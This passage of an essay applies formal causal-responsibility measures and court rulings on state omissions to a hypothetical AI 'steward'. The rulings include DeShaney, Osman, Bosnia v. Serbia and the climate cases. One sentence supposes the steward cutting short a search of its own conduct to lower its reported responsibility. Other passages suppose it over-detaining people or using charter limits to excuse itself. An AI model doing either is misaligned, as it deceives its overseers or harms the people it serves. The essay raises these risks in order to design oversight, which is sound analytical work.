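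Because this method uses the Shapley value, the 700 copies at the reservoir each get a share of 1/700, and together they get 1, the same as a single agent would. The fire is different because the arsonist is not one of the copies. Copies that could each have stopped the fire shrink everybody's share, as the 98 idle neighbours do, and 700 of them cut the arsonist's share from 1/2 to 1/701.

Mu and Najib assume that an agent's strategy depends only on the system's current state. Modeling a steward that remembers which districts it has neglected would require including those memories in the state, which would make the model larger.

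### What the calculation costs

Audita took 0.92 seconds to analyse an incident with 8 candidate causes, 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14. Each extra candidate roughly doubles the time. At that rate, 40 candidates would take about 130 years, and treating each of 700 copies as a candidate would be infeasible.

Better programming can't remove this growth in general unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. Chockler and Halpern show that one can find a degree of responsibility by repeatedly asking whether it is at least some value, halving the range of possible answers each time. A model with a million variables needs only about twenty such questions, but answering even one can be extremely hard because it requires finding a small enough contingency among a huge number of them.

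If every variable has only two values, a contingency is easy to check once it has been found. With more values, checking can be hard too, because the original definition requires the outcome to stay the same whichever of the variables on the causal path are returned to their actual values. Halpern lists lower complexity among the advantages of his modified definition. Computing a degree of blame takes more work, since it requires a degree of responsibility for every situation the agent considers possible.

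If a model of a society had one yes-or-no variable for each of eight billion people, the number of sets of variables one might freeze would have about 2.4 billion digits. Mu and Najib's method needs memory that grows only moderately with the size of the model, but the model lists every possible state of the system, and just forty yes-or-no facts produce about a trillion states.

These are worst cases, and many questions about a steward are much easier. Checking whether a single act or omission was a but-for cause only requires solving the model again with that choice changed. The calculation for the 700 doses took a few lines of arithmetic because the copies are interchangeable. Attribution is hard when many different contributors could partly replace one another, as in a famine or a banking crisis, and people would probably want an answer about those more than about a burned shed.

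Audita keeps its models small by including only messages with a recorded path to the outcome. In a factory, this may leave only a handful of messages. If a steward's systems respond to everybody, almost everyone's messages would have a path to almost every outcome, so somebody would have to decide which paths to leave out.

The alternative is to search only part of the model. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) looks for causes with Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the branches that look most promising, and computes degrees of responsibility from the causes it finds. A partial search can miss the smallest cause and so report too low a degree. If a steward ran the search on its own conduct, it could lower its reported degree of responsibility by stopping early, so a regulator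 should fix the length of the search beforehand.

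## The state that failed to protect: how courts limit responsibility for preventable harm

Courts assign responsibility for preventable harm without searching through contingencies, and sometimes the defendant is a government. Of the agents that already exist, a government is the closest to a steward. Its police, inspectors, roads and prisons could have prevented a large share of the murders, floods and crashes in its territory, and a victim who sues can usually name something it might have done. Courts have therefore had to limit the responsibility of a defendant whose omissions are but-for causes of a great deal of harm.

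### Whether a government can omit anything

One possible limit is to hold governments responsible for what they do but not for what they fail to do. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that this distinction does not hold for governments. They ask what would follow if, as one study estimated, each execution prevented about eighteen murders. Many opponents of the death penalty would still say that a state kills when it executes someone, but only fails to prevent murders when it does not.

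Sunstein and Vermeule reply that a government must have some policy on murder. Suppose it can choose between Package A, which consists of prison terms and programmes to stop reoffending, and Package B, which adds capital punishment. Choosing A is as much a decision as choosing B, even if officials only leave old laws in place. Sunstein and Vermeule imagine an absolute monarch who has defined murder, set the limits of self-defence and fixed the prison terms. When her subjects kill each other, she says she is free, like any private person, not to intervene. Her claim is incoherent, they argue, because her own rules help determine how often her subjects kill.

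Sunstein and Vermeule also think that the best reasons for excusing private people's omissions do not apply to officials. People who harm others usually show a worse character than people who fail to help, but that matters little when we evaluate a policy. A general duty to help would take away much of a private person's freedom, but officials lose no freedom when citizens ask them to act against domestic violence. Both points apply to a steward too. A third reason for excusing omissions is that a legal system could not review everything that each person failed to do. They doubt that this excuses governments, but it is harder to dismiss for a steward, who would have too many omissions for any court to review one by one.

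The causal tests support Sunstein and Vermeule on the narrow point that a government's choice of policy can cause the deaths it fails to prevent. If Package B means ten executions and 180 fewer murders than Package A, choosing A is a but-for cause of the 180 murders and choosing B is a but-for cause of the ten executions, with a degree of responsibility of 1 for each death. But it doesn't follow that a government is at fault for every death that another policy would have prevented. Sunstein and Vermeule say that rejecting the distinction between acts and omissions "only begins the analysis", because one must still ask which policy is better overall. A large road-building project may be justified even though it will predictably kill some workers.

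Critics of Sunstein and Vermeule deny that executions are morally like the murders a state fails to prevent. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, calls the deterrence studies highly suspect and argues that even if they are right, executions are a distinctive wrong because the state kills on purpose and punishes without justification. She adds that Sunstein and Vermeule's argument would commit us to other brutal punishments. *Killing in Good Conscience* makes a similar objection. Sunstein and Vermeule accept part of this. They say that if torturing one torturer would prevent eighteen acts of torture, the case for a ban on state torture would be "greatly weakened", although the risk of abuse might still justify a ban.

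Lee (2011), in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, grants that governments cannot help acting but thinks Sunstein and Vermeule have attacked the wrong distinction. Their opponents care about the difference between doing harm and allowing it, and one can allow harm by means of an act. Following the philosopher Philippa Foot, Lee holds that what matters is whether the agent started the harmful sequence or let it continue. He also thinks their argument proves too much. After Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995, one study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. If the government killed those people by repealing the limits, it might be morally obliged to set an absurdly low one.

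Yet Lee doesn't think the state is excused just because it allowed a harm rather than doing it. In one of his examples, a prison guard offers to free five children if Sophie, a prisoner, shoots another prisoner. Perhaps she must refuse if the children are strangers, but that is much less clear if they are her own, because refusing would breach her duty to protect them. A government likewise has a duty to protect its people. Lee concludes that it must also respect limits on its own power, and that the duty to protect does not automatically take priority when the two conflict. A steward would have both kinds of duty, so it matters how courts have defined each.

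### A child left with a violent father

The narrowest duty comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989). Joshua DeShaney lived in Wisconsin with his father, whose second wife told the police in 1982 that he had hit the boy. A year later Joshua was hospitalized with bruises. The county took temporary custody of him, decided it had too little evidence of abuse, and returned him to his father. Over the following months a caseworker noted suspicious injuries to his head but did nothing more. In March 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him into a coma and left him with severe, permanent brain damage.

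Joshua and his mother sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. They lost six to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the clause limits what a state may do and doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum level of safety. A state therefore isn't liable under it for injuries it could have prevented with services it had no duty to provide. A state does have a duty to protect people such as prisoners, whom it holds against their will and so prevents from looking after themselves. Neither the county's knowledge of the danger nor its stated wish to help gave it a constitutional duty to protect Joshua.

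The appeals court rejected the claim because it found that the county had no duty and that the link between its conduct and the injuries was too weak. The Supreme Court relied only on the lack of a duty, so its ruling does not deny that the county's inaction was a but-for cause of Joshua's injuries, which it very probably was.

The judges disagreed about the baseline. The majority said the county left Joshua "in no worse position" than if it had never acted, which is an inaction baseline like the ones engineers tried for AI agents. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Wisconsin law sent every report of child abuse to the county's social services department. Neighbours, police officers and hospital staff passed on what they knew and could then feel they had done their part. Without the department, one of them might have done more. Brennan argued that a state that cuts off other sources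 of help and then refuses its own "cannot wash its hands" of the result.

Under the majority's rule, a steward that starts no fires and locks nobody up would have no constitutional duty to put fires out. Under Brennan's, it might have that duty almost everywhere, because people who had a steward would probably stop paying for fire brigades. Brennan's duty would still have had limits, since he would not have held a caseworker liable for negligence alone or for a mistaken professional judgment.

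Sunstein and Vermeule attribute the rule in *DeShaney* largely to judges' limited ability to enforce a duty of protection. If they are right, we can infer little from the ruling about what a government morally owes, and a regulator with better information might not need such a blunt limit. But Rehnquist also gave a reason unrelated to the weakness of courts. If the officials had taken Joshua away too soon, his father could probably have accused them under the same clause of intruding on the family.

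### What the police ought to have known

European judges have accepted a wider duty to protect people from crime but limited it in other ways. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher named Paget-Lewis became fixated on a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 he shot the boy and his father, wounding Ahmet and killing his father. The family complained that the police had failed to protect them.

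The court held that the police can breach a person's right to life by failing to stop somebody else's crime. Under the test in *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a claimant has to establish that

- the authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of a real and immediate risk to the life of one or more identified individuals from the criminal acts of a third party;
- they failed to take measures within the scope of their powers; and
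- those measures, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid the risk.

The European Court of Human Rights gave two reasons for limiting this duty. A broader duty could place an "impossible burden" on the authorities, and the police must respect due process and other guarantees that restrict what they may do to prevent crime.

The Osmans lost because the European Court of Human Rights found no point at which the police knew, or ought to have known, that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk. The family argued that the police had missed chances to search Paget-Lewis's home for evidence linking him to some graffiti, have him detained under the Mental Health Act, and look harder for him after he disappeared. The court could not say that these steps "would in fact have" ended the threat.

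The test requires only measures that *might have been expected* to avoid the risk, but the court's remark about the missed opportunities is stricter and comes close to requiring proof that taking them would have worked. A bereaved family can seldom prove what a search would have found. A steward could perhaps simulate the search, but the family's case would then depend on evidence from the defendant.

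### Influence over other people's crimes

Unlike the two earlier rulings, the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007) deals with a state's failure to prevent a crime outside its own borders. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The court held that this was genocide and that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent it, but did not find that Serbia had committed it.

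The court based the duty on Serbia's capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide. That capacity depends partly on facts such as distance and political ties, and partly on what international law allows the state to do. Serbia had close ties with the Bosnian Serbs. According to Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes*, there was no evidence that the Serbian authorities could clearly have foreseen the massacre, but the court thought the deep hatred between the two sides should have alerted them to the possibility. Serbia could not show that it had used its influence to stop the killing.

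Serbia could not have defended itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed. The court reasoned that several states acting together might succeed where one would not, so each must do its part. Suppose that stopping the killers required pressure from all three of the states involved, and none applied it. No single state's inaction is then a but-for cause, and the 1/(k + 1) rule gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Under the court's approach, each state with the necessary influence has still breached its duty.

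Law Times reports that the court ordered no compensation because nothing showed that the genocide had resulted from Serbia's failure to prevent it. The court would have awarded compensation only if it could be sufficiently certain that Serbia's efforts would have averted the killing. Finding a breach therefore required almost no causal link, while awarding compensation required something close to but-for causation.

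A steward would have the capacity to influence almost everybody, so this criterion wouldn't shorten its list of duties by much. The duty in *Bosnia v. Serbia* stays manageable because it concerns a single, exceptionally grave crime. The steward's charter narrows its duties in the same way with its article on attacks that would kill many people.

### Harm to which every country contributes

Climate change makes the causal question harder for claimants, because almost no country's emissions determine whether a particular heatwave happens. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women complained that their government had done too little to protect them from the effects of climate change. The court rejected the individual women's claims because they had not met an especially high threshold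 for counting as victims, but it allowed the association's claim and found Switzerland in breach.

The law firm Leigh Day explains that a claimant doesn't have to prove that the harm would have been avoided if the state had met its obligations. It is enough that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". A state also can't excuse itself by pointing to other countries' responsibility.

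The word "mitigating" matters because a country can make a harm less severe without preventing it. Suppose that a country produces one thousandth of the emissions behind two degrees of warming, and that warming rises in proportion to emissions. Had the country emitted nothing, the world would be 0.002 degrees cooler. That difference will hardly ever determine whether a heatwave occurs, but it makes the heat slightly worse, as do the emissions of every other country. A small emitter can thus pass or fail the but-for test on the same facts, depending on whether the model gives the harm two values (a heatwave occurred or it didn't) or many (how hot it got).

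Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar writing on the Verfassungsblog in 2024, finds the court's reasoning about causation confusing and thinks it unclear how the judges used the "real prospect" test to find a breach. In a later chapter, Stoyanova (2024) asks which duties in the judgment can guide what states do. A steward also needs a notion of responsibility that can guide it, since it has to know its duties before it acts. The court criticized Switzerland for not setting a carbon budget, a total for the greenhouse gases it may still emit. That criticism does give guidance, because anyone can check whether a budget exists without tracing the causes of any heatwave.

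The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in its 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. Foster (2025) summarizes the main duty as due diligence, which requires states to do their utmost to mitigate climate change. An Earth.Org article, *ICJ Advisory Opinion*, adds that due diligence depends on what is reasonable in a state's circumstances and on how serious the risk is. The American Society of International Law explains that a state commits a wrong by breaching such obligations, for example by failing to regulate private companies, and not by emitting greenhouse gases as such.

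According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world*, a state can be found responsible without proof of causation, but a claim for reparation requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) divided this into two questions: whether climate change produced the event or trend, and how far the resulting damage can be attributed to a particular state. The court accepted that the link is "more tenuous" than for local pollution but not impossible to prove, and it refused to presume the link. Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations* notes that a state remains responsible even if other causes contributed to the same damage.

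### Where the courts put the limits

| Ruling | What mainly limits responsibility | Causal link required |
|---|---|---|
| *DeShaney* | The duty covers only people the state holds against their will | Not decided |
| *Osman* | Knowledge of a real and immediate risk; reasonable measures within lawful powers | The measures might have been expected to avoid the risk |
| *Bosnia v. Serbia* | The duty concerns one crime and depends on influence | Almost none for the breach; near but-for for compensation |
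| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | Reasonable regulation; strict rules on who may sue | A real prospect of reducing the harm |
| Climate opinion of 2025 | Due diligence, judged by circumstances and risk | None for the breach; direct and certain for reparation |

In all five cases, the judges limit responsibility mainly by asking what the state had to do, what it knew and which measures were reasonable. Causation matters little until somebody claims compensation. Only then does the causal test give a government much protection, and it protects weak governments most. Serbia could argue that nobody knew whether its efforts would have worked, and a small country can argue that its emissions made no measurable difference. A steward could seldom make either argument, so if it breached a duty, it would usually owe compensation as well.

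Since his 1985 work on the NESS test, Wright has argued that a court should decide separately whether the defendant behaved wrongly, whether the wrongful aspect of the conduct contributed to the injury, and whether some principle should still limit liability. Only the second question is about causation, and Wright considers it a question of fact. He objects when lawyers say that something "was not a cause" but mean that the defendant should not have to pay. Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering conflicts with this separation because it lets norms help decide what counts as a cause.

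His second question is useful for a steward that is always acting. If an unlicensed but careful driver hits a child who runs into the road, her driving contributed to the injury, but her lack of a licence did not. Similarly, a regulator should ask whether the steward's *breach* contributed to a crash, not just whether its timing plan did. In Ana's case it did. The breach was the shortened gap between green lights, and she would not have been hurt under a plan that kept to the rule. When Ben crashed the next day, the steward had kept to the rule, so no breach contributed to his crash.

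### Two failures at the same time

Wright's separation also matters when two parties both fail to act and either failure would have been enough for the harm. In a case that American lawyers often discuss, a hire firm had not repaired a car's brakes, and the driver never tried to use them before hitting a pedestrian. Let R = 1 if the firm repairs the brakes, B = 1 if the driver presses the pedal, and C = 1 if the car hits the pedestrian. Then

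C = 1 − R × B,

with R and B both 0. Repairing the brakes would have changed nothing, because nobody pressed the pedal, and pressing the pedal would have changed nothing, because the brakes did not work. Neither failure is a but-for cause. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition both are causes, each with degree of responsibility 1/2.

Wright thinks only the driver's failure caused the injury. Bad brakes contribute to a collision by failing when someone uses them, and the driver never used them. We can express this by adding a variable F = B × (1 − R), for "the driver brakes and the brakes fail", and writing C = max(1 − B, F). If we hold F at its actual value of 0 and have the driver brake, the pedestrian is safe, so the driver's failure is a cause with degree 1, and the firm's failure is no longer a cause.

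Not everyone accepts this, because the result depends on which variable we add to the model. If we instead add G = R × (1 − B), for "the brakes are sound and nobody uses them", and write C = max(1 − R, G), the result is reversed and the firm is the only cause. As with the reservoir, the better variable is the one that stands for a separate physical event, which favours F and Wright. Even so, the choice of variable could decide who pays for the pedestrian's injuries.

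Suppose a steward never repairs a valley's flood sirens, and the council responsible for sounding them sleeps through the storm. By Wright's reasoning, only the council's failure caused the drownings. This would change if the council had stopped trying to sound the sirens because it had known for years that they were broken. Whether it tried would then depend on whether the sirens were repaired (B = R), so repairing them would have prevented the drownings, and the steward's failure would be a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1. A regulator should therefore find out why nobody tried the sirens.

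The steward broke its duty to maintain the sirens in either case. A regulator that separates breach from causation can penalize the steward for leaving them broken even if this caused no deaths, much as the judges in *Bosnia v. Serbia* found a breach without awarding compensation.

### The arson case under the *Osman* test

The *Osman* test distinguishes between the steward's thousand fires, which the formal tests treated alike because the steward could have stopped any of them. Most of the burned buildings were empty, so nobody's life was at risk and the steward breached no duty of this kind. It plainly breached its duty to the family of five, who were identified people in a burning house. The steward was watching them through its cameras and didn't send a free crew, though doing so was well within its powers.

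If the steward has only one crew and sends it to the family, it has taken the reasonable measure and is not in breach for any of the other 999 fires, even if there were people in some of them. If it sends the crew to the garden shed instead, it is in breach for the family. Under the normality ordering it was also responsible for the other 998 losses, but here it isn't, because the test covers one particular risk and one reasonable response to it. This improves on the causal tests, and a steward could apply the test before sending anyone.

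The *Osman* test works less well in cases such as a virus escaping from a laboratory. Millions of people are at risk, but nobody can identify who will die, and the leak may not be a crime. Read literally, the test would give the steward no duty to prevent two million deaths but a firm duty to prevent five. The climate rulings suggest fixing this with a separate duty to keep sensible general rules in place. For the laboratory, these could include regular inspections and a pressure sensor on every air filter.

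The *Osman* test also leaves out property, because it applies the right to life. A city that loses a thousand warehouses in one night has suffered a disaster even if everybody got out, and the steward's failure to send any crews surely needs explaining. A charter would have to add property and whatever else people want protected.

### Which limits a steward would keep

The limits in *Osman* reflect the constraints on police forces, which have too few officers, know little about most people's plans, and face legal restrictions on what they may do. It is not obvious that the same limits should apply to an agent that has plenty of crews and knows far more.

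Scarcity would excuse the steward less often. It couldn't plead an impossible burden if it had a crew for every fire, though it still could if it faced two disasters with only one rescue ship. Some preventive measures would also burden other people, however capable the steward was. Closing every road in icy weather would prevent some deaths but make life miserable for everyone who needed to travel, so a court could find it unreasonable even if the steward could do it easily.

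Ignorance would protect the steward much less because, as with the degree of blame, what an agent "ought to have known" grows with its power to find things out. The other conditions about knowledge would weaken too. A steward might often be able to name a future victim, which the police can rarely do. Requiring the risk to be immediate would become odd. The steward might see years ahead that a building's wiring was going to fail, but it would have no duty to act when the repair was cheapest, because the risk would not yet be immediate.

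Suppose the steward works out that 200 people in a city each have a 5% chance of committing murder this month, so it should expect ten murders. A police force might have known about one or two of these people. The court in *Osman* set no figure for a "real" risk, but if 5% is enough, the steward has 200 threats to deal with at once. It could stop all ten murders by locking up all 200 people, but about 190 of them would not have killed anyone.

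The steward may have plenty of cells and quite accurate estimates, so neither scarcity nor ignorance can be relied on to prevent it from doing this. The law has to prevent it, by limiting detention to people who have done something to deserve it or who pose a danger that a court has examined. Of the three limits, only legal restrictions on the steward's powers don't weaken as its abilities grow. Rehnquist's remark about the charges that Joshua's father could have brought has more force here, because a steward with enough power to protect everyone could also use it to intrude on them.

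Legal limits restrain the steward only while somebody else writes and can enforce them. They can also excuse too much. If a charter forbade the steward to enter private homes in order to prevent spying, the steward could cite it as a reason not to rescue a family from a fire.

A restriction on one measure does not rule out the others, though. A steward that may not enter the house may still be allowed to telephone the family, call the neighbours or alert a human fire crew. The judges in *Bosnia v. Serbia* similarly required Serbia to use whatever lawful influence it had. If the steward can see that its charter leaves it no adequate way to prevent some kind of death, it can tell the legislature before the next fire.
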